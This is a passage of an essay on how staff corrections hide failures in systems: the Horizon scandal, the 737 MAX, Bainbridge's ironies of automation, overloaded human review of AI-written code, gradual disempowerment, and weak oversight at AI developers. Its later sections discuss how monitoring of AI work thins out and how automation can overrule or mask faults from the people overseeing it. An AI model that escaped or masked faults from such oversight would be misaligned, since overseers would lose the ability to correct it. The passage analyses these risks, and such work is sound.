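| Errors in the log if staff count everything | 10 | 5 | 200 |

Now suppose the hospital saves money by removing the staff who check orders. On the ward with alert nurses, patients receive 200 wrong doses in every 10,000 instead of 10. On the ward with good software, they still receive 5. If the nurses stay but catch 90% of wrong orders instead of 95%, twice as many wrong doses reach patients.

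Real staff may correct far less than this. At the two hospitals that Kinlay and colleagues cited, staff had detected only 13% of the errors that arose from the software. If they corrected 13% of errors in time, stopping all correction would increase wrong doses by about 15%, compared with a twentyfold increase on the ward with alert nurses. A manager therefore needs to know what share of errors staff correct.

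The formula treats the three factors as independent, but nurses with more wrong orders than they can handle will correct a smaller share of them, and a sudden increase in errors may make people start counting again. Staff also cause errors, so removing them would remove some failures. The formula also treats all errors alike, although large ones are easier to notice. For a log that contained only injuries, it would need another factor, the chance that a wrong dose hurts the patient. Small counts also vary by chance. A ward that averages 5 recorded errors in 10,000 orders will usually record anything from 1 to 10, so one batch can't reliably distinguish it from a ward that averages 10.

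Despite these gaps, the formula shows why the log alone can't tell the wards apart, since the one number it gives depends on three unknowns. To learn more, someone has to change one factor while holding the others fixed, or find a place where this has happened. The last two rows of the table show that withdrawing correction identifies the ward that relies on its nurses, and that stricter counting identifies the ward that ignores its errors. Better software wouldn't distinguish the wards, because halving the number of wrong orders would halve the number of log entries on all three.

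### When staff stop correcting

Workers sometimes deliberately stop making up for an institution's failures. In a work-to-rule, they come to work but do only what the written rules require. The buildings, machines and procedures stay the same, so a sudden decline in performance suggests that the institution relied on work that nobody had written down.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes this kind of protest by Paris taxi drivers, who can bring traffic to a halt by obeying every regulation in the traffic code. He argues that formal systems depend on informal practices their rules don't describe, and that planners cannot create these practices by issuing more rules. On the ward, they would include borrowing a scanner from next door or ringing a doctor about an order that looks odd.

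The taxi drivers' example shows that informal practice keeps traffic moving, but not that it keeps anyone safe. Slow traffic may well injure fewer people than fast traffic. Likewise, a hospital ward that worked to rule might deliver drugs hours late but give fewer wrong doses, because nurses would no longer skip the second check to save time. A study that used a work-to-rule to assess safety on a ward would therefore have to count wrong doses per order as well as delays.

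A work-to-rule can also undo drift. In 1968 PATCO, an American air traffic controllers' union, told its members to strictly follow the official standards for separating aircraft. Long delays followed, which suggests that controllers had been moving traffic faster than the standards allowed. Perhaps they were skilled enough to know when a smaller gap was safe, or perhaps years without a collision had made a dangerous gap look normal. The delays fit both explanations, so to tell them apart a researcher would need to know how often aircraft came dangerously close before and during the protest.

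Such protests have other drawbacks as experiments. Unions usually announce them, so a hospital can postpone operations and reduce the number of patients at risk. Nurses in a dispute would still stop a tenfold overdose if they saw one, so the most important compensation remains. The protesters also want the effect to look large.

An ordinary staffing change might make a better test. Suppose agency nurses replace the regular staff on some wards for a week, while the software, rules and number of nurses stay the same. The agency nurses have similar training but don't know, as the regular staff do, that the default strength for a certain drug is always wrong. If more wrong doses reach patients on these wards than on similar wards that kept their regular staff, local knowledge was probably protecting patients. The hospital would ideally choose the wards at random, because the comparison would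 be unfair if it used agency nurses only on its busiest wards. Someone would also need to review drug charts on every ward, because agency nurses may be more or less willing than regular ones to report errors.

### When the equipment changes

In one well-known aviation case, the equipment changed while the pilots' job stayed much the same. Crews sometimes fly a working aircraft into a hillside or the sea because they don't realise how low they are. A ground-proximity warning system measures the aircraft's height above the ground and sounds an alarm if that height shrinks too fast. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to land near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The FAA then required the system on large airliners, and such crashes became much rarer among them in the following years.

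If the alarm caused the fall in crashes, pilots' skill alone had not been enough to prevent them. This is plausible because people can compensate only for problems they notice, and a crew that believes it has plenty of height sees nothing to correct.

But other things changed besides the alarm. After the Virginia crash, the authorities clarified what pilots should do when a controller clears them to approach, and engineers gave controllers radar software that warned them of aircraft flying too low. Airlines later trained crews to question a captain's mistakes, and more airports acquired equipment that guides aircraft down at a safe angle. Any of these changes could have prevented some crashes, so simply comparing the years before and after the alarm was introduced would overstate its effect.

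Researchers can compare airlines or countries that fitted the alarm in different years. If crashes fell soon after each fitting date, a single worldwide improvement in training would not easily explain the drop. Researchers can also look at accidents that the alarm could not have prevented, such as aircraft running off the end of a runway. If those became rarer just as quickly, the cause was probably something more general than the alarm.

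The alarm's weaknesses provide another way to check whether it was preventing crashes. Early versions sensed only the ground directly below, so they gave little warning of steep ground ahead. In 1995 an American Airlines jet strayed off course near Cali, Colombia, and its crew had only about 12 seconds of warning before it struck a mountain. Later versions can look ahead by comparing the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. If the alarm was preventing crashes, most of the remaining crashes should have involved situations it handled badly, and the newer version should have reduced crashes further.

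The alarm prevents a crash only if a pilot hears it, believes it and climbs, so even a well-measured fall in crashes would not be due to the equipment alone. To separate these contributions, an airline could count genuine alarms as well as crashes. If crews still descend too low as often as before, the hazard remains, and the aircraft depend on both the alarm and the pilots' response each time. If genuine alarms also become rarer, something earlier in the flight has improved.

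### When someone recounts the failures

Sometimes an outsider re-examines outcomes that an institution had explained away, so neither the equipment nor the staff's work has to change. This happened at the British Post Office, which began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. Every four or five weeks, subpostmasters, who run branches under contract, compared the cash and stock in their branch with Horizon's figures. If there was less cash than Horizon's figures showed, the Post Office could hold the subpostmaster liable for the shortfall.

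Software can report a shortfall when no money is missing. In a hypothetical case, a customer deposits £200 and a fault makes Horizon record the deposit twice. Horizon's records then show £400 going into the till when only £200 did, so the branch appears to be £200 short.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, had discovered before the launch that it could show false losses. A number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, also knew or should have known. Yet for practical purposes the Post Office maintained "the fiction that its data was always accurate". It blamed shortfalls on the people who ran the branches, and between 2000 and 2013 it prosecuted subpostmasters and others in England and Wales based on Horizon's data.

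Many subpostmasters covered shortfalls with their own money. This made the accounts balance, but it left the error uncorrected and moved the harm to the subpostmaster, and the Post Office did not count it as a failure of Horizon. In the formula, these payments belong under n, although they are easy to mistake for c because, from the Post Office's side, someone had dealt with the problem, which resembled compensation.

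About 555 subpostmasters eventually sued. The High Court judge, Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, considered each version of Horizon separately.

| Version | Years in use | Finding in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy Horizon | 2000 to 2010 | "not remotely robust" |
| HNG-X, the first online version | 2010 to 2017 | Slightly better, but its robustness was "questionable" |
| HNG-A | From 2017 | "relatively robust", with only isolated false discrepancies |

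He had good reason to keep the versions apart. The experts on both sides agreed that Horizon had improved partly because the Post Office had fixed faults it found in live use. The quality of the software in 2019 was therefore not evidence that the accounts from 2005 were reliable, since those faults might still have been there at the time. Similarly, a hospital should start a new record when it installs a major update, rather than count the old version's good years in favour of the new one.

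Fraser also had to decide whether Horizon should get credit for errors that people put right. When Horizon's data disagreed with that of a bank or the National Lottery, for example, the Post Office could issue a "transaction correction" that changed the branch's accounts. The Post Office's expert, Dr Worden, considered these corrections an essential countermeasure and relied on them in his assessment. Fraser excluded them because both sides had agreed that "Horizon" meant only the hardware, software, branch communications equipment and data centres.

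In terms of the formula, Worden was judging f(1 − c), the errors left after correction, while Fraser was judging f. Both measures are useful, but for different questions. A customer who wants to know whether her savings will be right at the end of the month cares about the errors left after correction. A court deciding whether a shortfall on a screen proves theft needs to know how often the software produces false shortfalls, and how likely it is that someone would have found this one. In any case, Worden's evidence did not show that the older versions were reliable. He accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 faults that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts, and Fraser found more.

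The Post Office issued more than 100,000 corrections a year for much of the period, and Fraser treated that number as support for his conclusion. The number alone is weak evidence because a correction can also reverse a clerk's mistake or an error in a bank's data. It would have been more useful to know how many corrections dealt with faults in Horizon, and how many still stood after a subpostmaster disputed them, but those figures were not available for most of Horizon's life. Fujitsu also did not keep full records of the faults that subpostmasters had reported, and Fraser rejected the summary it produced as wholly unreliable. So neither organisation could have shown how much of Horizon's apparent accuracy came from the software and how much from correction.

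The claimants' expert, Mr Coyne, testified that even the newest version of Horizon needed far more corrections than comparable systems in banking and finance. Fraser accepted this and added that making those corrections might be the only sensible way to run Horizon. "Relatively robust" software could therefore still depend on a great deal of human work.

The lawsuit is unusually good evidence of normalisation because the judge was looking back at finished years. In 2019, nobody could improve the software of 2005 or go back and correct more of its errors. Instead, someone outside the Post Office examined shortfalls as possible failures of the system. But some shortfalls were real and came from mistakes in the branches, as the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry accepts. The court also did not calculate how often Horizon was wrong, so its judgment establishes a serious risk rather than a failure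 rate.

The finding that the newest version of Horizon was "relatively robust" has since become less secure. The Post Office's internal *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019) listed it as the judgment's one positive finding and said that the organisation had lost on virtually every other point. The inquiry's chair at first assumed that the current version was better than its predecessors, but after hearing from Fujitsu and from users, he wrote in 2025 that this assumption "may no longer be wholly justified". He left the details for a later volume, so his remark casts doubt on the earlier finding but does not overturn it.

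### What the Post Office could have checked

The inquiry reports that subpostmasters began complaining almost as soon as the Post Office introduced Horizon. A single complaint was weak evidence of a software fault, since a dishonest subpostmaster could also blame the software. But the Post Office could have believed some subpostmasters without believing all of them.

The Post Office installed Horizon gradually, finishing around the start of 2002. For more than two years, it could have compared branches that already had Horizon with similar branches still waiting for it. If shortfalls jumped wherever Horizon arrived, dishonesty would have been an unlikely explanation, because subpostmasters had no reason to start stealing in the order that engineers visited them. A jump would have given the Post Office a strong reason to check the software before accusing anyone, though it would not have proved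 that the software was at fault. Horizon might have exposed real thefts that earlier accounts had missed, and The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports new evidence of problems in Capture, an earlier accounting system.

Outside records offered another check. The Post Office's clients, including banks and the lottery operator, kept their own data on many transactions, and Horizon's data could disagree with theirs. Sampling branches with unexplained shortfalls and comparing their transactions in both sets of records would have shown some of Horizon's errors. It would have missed faults in transactions with no outside record, such as a sale of stamps for cash.

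The Post Office instead relied on Horizon itself to reveal its faults. Its automated checks caught some, but Fraser found that others went undiscovered for years and that the system did not alert subpostmasters to them. NASA's approach to the shuttle's flight software was much better. According to Feynman, a separate group tested the software as a critical customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious, although no shuttle had yet flown with it. He contrasted this with the boosters and engines, where standards had gradually slipped. Because the testers looked for faults before flight, a crew's skill or luck could not hide them.

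Information that did reach the top of the Post Office had little effect on what it said in public. In 2015, after a BBC programme about Horizon, it told subpostmasters there was no evidence that computer faults had caused money to go missing at the branches concerned. In July 2016 its board approved a strategy paper that described its IT as not fit for purpose. That month, its solicitors wrote that investigations had consistently pointed to human error or dishonest conduct in the branches. Fraser also found that the Post Office had investigated one fault rigorously in 2015 but decided a year later not to investigate other incidents, even though its chief executive had initially called for an urgent review.

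### Who pays for apparent robustness

A branch account that balances looks the same whether the software is right or a subpostmaster has emptied her savings to cover its errors. According to the BBC, people often had to repay tens of thousands of pounds. Leanne Young, who ran a branch in Bristol, said she and her parents sold their homes to pay off the debt.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry estimates that UK courts convicted about 1,000 people in cases based on Horizon evidence, and it says many hundreds were wrongly convicted. The Post Office also suspended thousands of subpostmasters. By mid-2025, about 10,000 people were eligible for financial redress. Families of 13 people told the Post Office or the media that false shortfalls had led their relatives to take their own lives. The inquiry's chair could not make a definitive finding about the cause of the deaths, but he considers a connection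 a real possibility.

The payments hid a cost, but they could also improve the Post Office's finances. When Horizon showed a shortfall that didn't exist, a subpostmaster who paid £10,000 to cover it gave the Post Office £10,000 it had never lost. The Post Office also decided whether a loss was real, demanded the money and, in England and Wales, brought the prosecution, so its own view of how well Horizon was working was unlikely to be reliable.

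Much of the cost came back later as compensation. The Justice Gap reports that claimants had received about £1.44 billion by 31 January 2026, and 2,434 people were still waiting for full redress. Fujitsu had admitted a "moral obligation" to contribute to the total cost of about £2 billion but had not yet paid anything.

Robustness always places a burden on someone, which is fine when those people have agreed to it and understand what it is for. The US Navy keeps its carriers safe through constant training. The nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study worked unpaid time at the end of their shifts, which did not appear in any count of injuries. On a ward that has stopped counting small errors, those errors still leave patients drowsy in the afternoon. Anyone assessing a clean record should list the people a failure would affect and ask them directly, because the record may cover only losses to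 the institution that keeps it.

The list also helps predict whether the institution will fix its faults. Subpostmasters had strong reason to want Horizon repaired, but they depended on the Post Office and Fujitsu to repair it. As long as subpostmasters covered the shortfalls, the Post Office had little financial reason to look for the cause.

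## What happens when AI enters an institution that depends on its staff

Suppose the invented ward buys an AI system that drafts drug orders. The system makes fewer mistakes than the old software, and the incident log has been clean for five years, so the hospital employs fewer pharmacists and nurses to check orders. If the log was clean because those people caught the mistakes, the hospital has given up its main protection, and nothing in its records shows the loss.

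The general argument has four steps:

1. Staff supply much of an institution's robustness by correcting failures.
2. Institutions keep few records of those corrections.
3. Automation removes some of the staff, gives the others more to check than they can manage, or lets their skills fade.
4. Nothing else makes the corrections instead.

If all four steps hold, automation removes a protection, and managers may not notice the loss until after an accident. Tucker and Edmondson's study of nurses partly supports the first two steps. The last two are claims about automation, and they don't hold everywhere.

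Even where they do hold, a better machine may make up for the loss. On the ward with alert nurses, 10 of the software's 200 wrong orders got past them. If AI halves the wrong orders to 100, the ward becomes safer as long as the nurses still correct more than 90%. If they correct only 85%, 15 wrong doses reach patients, five more than before.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mainly about industrial plants, is the classic account of how automation weakens the people it relies on. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible. Operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which often include taking over when the machine fails.

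Bainbridge explains why taking over from an automatic system is hard. Experienced operators can move a plant smoothly to a new setting, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. But skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching an automatic plant may be a beginner again. He has to take over when something is already wrong, and that requires more skill than usual. He also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening.

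Watching is difficult too. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Alarms can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm breaks. Some plants made operators write down readings to stay alert, but Bainbridge points out that people can copy numbers without taking them in.

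She adds that a company usually installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster or better than a person. The operator therefore can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The results can look acceptable even as a fault grows, because an automatic controller may compensate for the fault until it no longer can.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need help from their operators, may need the most spending on operator training. She also mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand. The same could be true of a hospital trial of AI with nurses who learned to check orders without it. Good results in the trial would not show how the ward will perform once those nurses retire.

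Bainbridge reasons mostly from other people's research, and some of her argument applies only when failures are rare. A nurse who finds three wrong orders a shift gets plenty of practice at catching them, and Bainbridge accepts that frequent alarms keep operators experienced. The danger is greatest when people seldom need to correct a machine but it still can't be left to run without them.

### What automation does in a cockpit

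Aviation has had decades to deal with these problems. At a seminar reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, one audience member complained that airlines expect crews to fly manually when something malfunctions, but normally require them to use automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing.

Rayo and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 18 aviation incidents and accidents to trace how the automation helped or hindered the crew. Woods (2025) lists their findings in a set of lecture slides, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*. Automated systems sometimes counteracted or overruled a crew's attempts to recover. One system could hide another's fault, or compensate for it until the aircraft reached an unusual state that was harder to recover from. Backups that looked separate could fail together because of hidden connections. False alerts could lead crews to do the wrong thing,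 and missing alerts could delay a diagnosis.

The re-analysis also found that crews were central to resolving these problems, mainly by changing which automated systems were in use. They still had to make corrections, and automation had made those corrections harder.

Eighteen cases that went badly can show what automation can do, but not how often it does it. An aircraft that corrects a pilot's mistake may leave no incident to investigate. Pilots also deal with far more malfunctions than accident reports describe. The Volpe Center, a US government research centre, found from data on normal flights that crews deal with malfunctions regularly.

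Hörhager (2025), in *Aircraft automation and human performance*, examined 496 incidents from a NASA reporting system. In critical situations, automation could add to pilots' mental workload and leave them less aware of what was happening. But pilots mostly rated it favourably, and accident rates have fallen. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, also accept that cockpit automation has benefited safety. Automation can therefore make some emergencies worse while flying as a whole becomes safer. Anyone who looks only at average accident rates, or only at accident reports, could miss one of these effects.

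### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. A Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019. In both crashes, which killed 346 people in total, false sensor readings led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

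Indonesian investigators said that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that the flight manual and crew training did not mention MCAS, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS fault as runaway trim, according to *Flying*. Runaway trim is a familiar emergency in which the part of the tail that raises or lowers the nose moves by itself, and pilots can stop it by cutting power to its motor.

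But the false readings also set off several other warnings at once. The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, said that the crews did not react as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) made seven recommendations to the FAA. According to Aerospace America, the board wanted tests to include every alert a fault could trigger, which Boeing's tests had not. The crews' first response could also prolong the problem. According to AirInsight's list of the Indonesian findings, pressing the switches to bring the nose back up reset MCAS, which could then activate again.

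The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew met the same fault on the same aircraft. They stopped the tail motor, adjusted the tail by hand with a wheel and completed the flight. An indicator should have revealed the sensor error, but Boeing had not developed it correctly. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that the crew therefore could not document the error, and maintenance staff could not trace it to the miscalibrated sensor. The first crew's skill had saved their passengers without fixing the fault, which the next crew then faced.

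Leveson's approach would start with MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. Boeing's safety assessment treated the loss of one sensor and a false reading from another as independent events and judged the combination beyond extremely improbable, but one false reading was enough to trigger MCAS. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) add in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing pointed regulators to the system's good performance on a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about.

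The accidents show that a company can write a safety case that relies on people to correct failures without checking whether they can. A hospital does the same if it approves an AI system because "a clinician will review every order" but never measures how many wrong orders the clinician catches. The accidents are not good evidence that automation erodes skill, since the pilots mainly lacked information.

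### Nurses who made a prediction tool usable

New software can also create corrective work. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins described an early example in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), a study of Sepsis Watch at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. The tool used machine learning to estimate which emergency patients were developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A nurse elsewhere in the hospital watched the results on a tablet and rang the emergency doctor about high-risk patients.

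The call was awkward because a nurse who had not seen the patient was telling a doctor what a computer had predicted. The nurses learned to look through the patient's chart first, call at a good moment and raise the prediction without seeming to challenge the doctor's judgement. Elish and Watkins call this repair work. They argue that the tool could not have fitted into the hospital without it, and that people who describe such projects as technical achievements tend to overlook it.

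The study did not measure how many patients the nurses' efforts helped, but it suggests that another hospital could make a mistake by buying the same software and sending the predictions straight to doctors' phones. That hospital would copy the part that appears in the technical papers and leave out the nurses.

### Twice as much code to check

Programmers have adopted AI faster than people in most other professions, and they keep unusually detailed records of who checks what. To change software, a developer submits a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it into the product. If a merged change causes trouble, somebody can undo, or "revert", it.

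*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of pull requests, according to the company's own labels.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
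|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09. The company's total output rose by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

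Reviewers did more than before, but the number of pull requests grew faster. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now about 310. People reviewed about 211 of them, up from 89, and the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. A smaller share of reviews included comments, because the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before.

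This is strong evidence that AI can overload the people who check its work, at least at this company. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and pushed hard for adoption, so He and colleagues consider its gains an upper bound rather than an industry average.

### What the flat rates can and cannot show

The extra code did not cause an obvious decline in quality. The merge rate fell only slightly, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell a little too. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same place than to open a new feature.

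The merge rate is weak evidence of code quality because reviewers decide what to merge. If they become more lenient, they may merge more bad code while the rate stays the same. Reverts are better evidence because they depend on what happens after the merge. If AI had made one change in ten unusable, the revert rate would have jumped. He et al. reasonably conclude that quality did not suddenly drop.

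A slower decline can still occur while the revert rate stays flat, because people revert only the faults they notice. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty both before and after AI arrives, and the number of changes rises 3.1 times. Only the 3.1 times rise is a real figure in this example.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Faulty changes | 20 | 62 |
| Share of faults that review catches | 1/2 | 1/4 |
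| Faults merged | 10 | about 47 |
| Share of merged faults that people notice and revert | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Reverts per 1,000 changes | 5 | 5 |
| Faults still in the product | 5 | about 31 |

The revert rate is identical, but about six times as many faults remain. People might notice a smaller share of faults because fewer of them have read the code, which is also why review catches fewer. The flat rate is equally consistent with AI reviewers catching everything that people used to catch. To find out which explanation is right, the company could pay experts to closely examine a random sample of merged changes.

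He and colleagues warn that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or how easy the code is to maintain. Code review also teaches developers how their colleagues' code works. The engineers in the STELLA report needed that kind of knowledge to repair failures nobody had foreseen, and a company can lose that knowledge long before it next needs it.

### Do people elsewhere check less?

The evidence from other software projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. People typically reviewed a smaller share of changes with traces of AI than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how colleagues treat its code. Review was much rarer among a group that the study calls fleet operators.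 Their review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% counting only projects active throughout.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the typical project merges almost nothing unreviewed, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. Projects that did skip reviews of agents' work skipped 69% of reviews for tests and 25% for bug fixes, which suggests that they save their attention for riskier changes. Even 25% is well above the rate for human work, which ranged from 8% to 14%.

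When people do review AI's work, they may also look at it more closely than they look at human work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than those from humans. He and colleagues found about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on human-written changes of similar size by the same author. So people do generally check AI's work, but they seem to run short of attention when the amount of work grows faster than the number of reviewers.

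A manager can make that shortage worse by using AI to run with fewer people. In *AI and Resilience*, Jeni Tennison argues that companies promote AI's efficiency when selling it for operations such as hospital bed management, and that a system working at 99% of capacity has no slack to absorb a shock. This is the saturation Woods describes, and AI can bring it closer by adding work or reducing staff.

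### Does AI make people less skilled?

Bainbridge's prediction about fading skills now has some direct support. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4% in the months after. The researchers did not assign AI at random, so a change in patients or a heavier workload might explain part of the fall.

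Other workers seem to learn from AI. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) describes research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond on 5,172 customer-support agents who gained access to an AI assistant at different times. The assistant helped them solve 15% more problems per hour on average. Agents with two months' experience who had it did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

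The two results may differ because the AI leaves people with different things to do. A support agent reads a suggested reply and can remember it for the next customer. A doctor whose screen highlights suspicious spots may get out of the habit of searching for them. On the ward, new nurses might learn from AI that explains why a dose is too high, but they would learn nothing from AI that changes the dose without telling them.

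Skill also protects people only if they use it. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaube and others in which doctors read chest X-rays with advice, some of it wrong. Wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate, whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert. Someone reviewing an AI's draft sees the AI's answer before forming her own, so her check is less independent than a second opinion.

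### Agents that have to work with people

Most of this evidence concerns one person checking one AI's output. Companies increasingly use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own and can act on other systems. Woods argues that designers should prepare these agents for joint activity, in which several people and machines do jobs that depend on one another while conditions keep changing.

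He starts from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine acts correctly according to its model of the world but cannot tell whether that model matches the world it is in, so somebody else has to notice any mismatch. Giving an agent more authority lets it do more harm before anyone notices.

The harm can also spread, because modern services depend on layers of other services. Woods's main example is the failure at Amazon's cloud-computing business on 20 October 2025, which disrupted many companies with no obvious connection to one another. Amazon traced the failure to two automated processes that were updating the same set of internet addresses. One process deleted records the other had just put into use, and engineers had to repair the damage by hand because the automation could not.

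Woods thinks developers overestimate how competent their systems are and underestimate how often the real world will surprise them. He wants them to test how well people and agents coordinate when an unexpected event interrupts their work, rather than testing each agent alone. He also wants people to be able to see what agents are about to do and reassign work among them. An explanation from the AI may not be enough. In one study he summarises, explanations did not improve how well people and AI performed together.

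No AI agent caused the Amazon failure, and Woods's other evidence comes largely from cockpits. He cites no trial showing that agents designed for joint activity do better than ordinary ones. His reasoning is still hard to dismiss, because an agent can pass every test it takes alone and still act in a way that leaves a colleague no time to respond, roughly as MCAS did.

### AI that corrects failures

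The strongest objection to the argument is that AI can make the corrections itself. If AI catches more errors than the staff did, an institution can lose some of its human checks and become more robust.

Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on a randomised trial of breast-cancer screening in about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read every scan, as usual. In the other, AI sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most scans and two read only those with the highest risk. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers, with 44% less reading work and hardly any more false alarms.

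The fourth step of the argument is therefore false for this task, because something did replace the missing reader. But the trial's result is limited in two ways. A radiologist still looked at every scan, so the trial did not test AI working alone. The radiologists had also presumably trained by reading scans without AI, so they resemble the former manual operators in Bainbridge's plants.

The evidence on AI code reviewers is weaker. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied GitHub's Copilot reviewer. Compared with pull requests Copilot did not review, reviewed ones from people merged at a rate about 4% higher, and reviewed ones from bots at a rate about 21% lower. The reviewer may have helped hold back poor work, or bots may just submit more of it. Neither figure measures how many faults the AI found.

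An AI that checks another AI's work may share its blind spots, particularly if both learned from similar data, so both could fail for the same reason. A hospital could test for this by giving the checker orders that the first system is known to have got wrong and comparing its results with a pharmacist's.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument from the loss of a nurse or pilot who corrects mistakes to the loss of whatever keeps whole institutions serving people.

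"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people influence economies, governments and culture partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy, and partly because these systems need them to run. Companies need workers, who can leave, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can resist or refuse. If AI could do all this work more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to keep people healthy, educated or content. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI companies would depend much less on its citizens' earnings.

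This can happen without any AI seizing power. Each company or ministry replaces some of its staff for sensible reasons, and those that refuse fall behind competitors. The changes also reinforce one another, since people with less economic power find it harder to influence the laws that might protect them. The influence people lose, like the nurse's phone call, was never part of the institution's design, so nobody has the job of preserving it.

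The argument depends on AI eventually replacing most human work, but the evidence from software shows people becoming a bottleneck rather than unnecessary. Formal protections might also outlast people's economic importance. Many countries pay pensions to people who no longer work, and Norway has stayed democratic despite large oil revenues. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and that Norway was a democracy before it found oil. No country has yet tested whether rights survive when almost nobody's labour is needed.

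Being needed has not always protected people either. The Post Office could not run its branches without subpostmasters, yet it took their money and prosecuted them for years. A lawsuit finally helped them. The judge had the power to examine the Post Office's claims and the independence to reject them.

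## Whether AI developers are getting used to warning signs

Few outsiders can examine an AI company's claims the way that judge examined the Post Office's. The companies that build the most capable models mostly write their own safety rules, run their own tests and decide for themselves which results are worrying. Barkett and colleagues argue that this makes them prone to the process Vaughan found at NASA, where each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. They think a company can drift in this way even if it completes all its safety procedures and its staff mean well.

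### Four pressures on AI companies

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from research on earlier disasters and look for each of them in AI companies.

The first is production pressure. AI companies are racing one another, and the United States is racing China, so a safety test that might delay a release threatens the company's position. People who want to wait then have to prove that a model is dangerous, when those who want to release it should have to prove that it is safe. Barkett and colleagues see the same reversal of the burden of proof at NASA before the Challenger launch.

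When a company releases a model that passed its tests and nothing terrible happens, staff count this as evidence that the model was safe and the tests were good. This gives them false assurance and makes it harder to argue for stricter tests next time. The inference is even weaker than NASA's from past shuttle flights, because those flights used much the same vehicle, while the next AI model is usually more capable than the last one.

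Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure hides a problem. It arises at AI developers because safety researchers, product teams and executives see different information. A safety team may document an alarming result but have no power over the release. Barkett and colleagues point to researchers who resigned publicly and complained that their companies put products before safety.

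The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. AI companies often set the standard as well as check whether they meet it. The expertise needed to judge advanced models also builds up inside the companies that make them, so outsiders fall further behind with each generation.

These conditions make normalisation likely, but they don't establish that it has happened. Airlines compete fiercely too, and flying has become safer. "Erosion" is also an odd word for the oversight of AI, because Barkett and colleagues themselves call AI governance embryonic, and oversight that was never strong has had little chance to erode.

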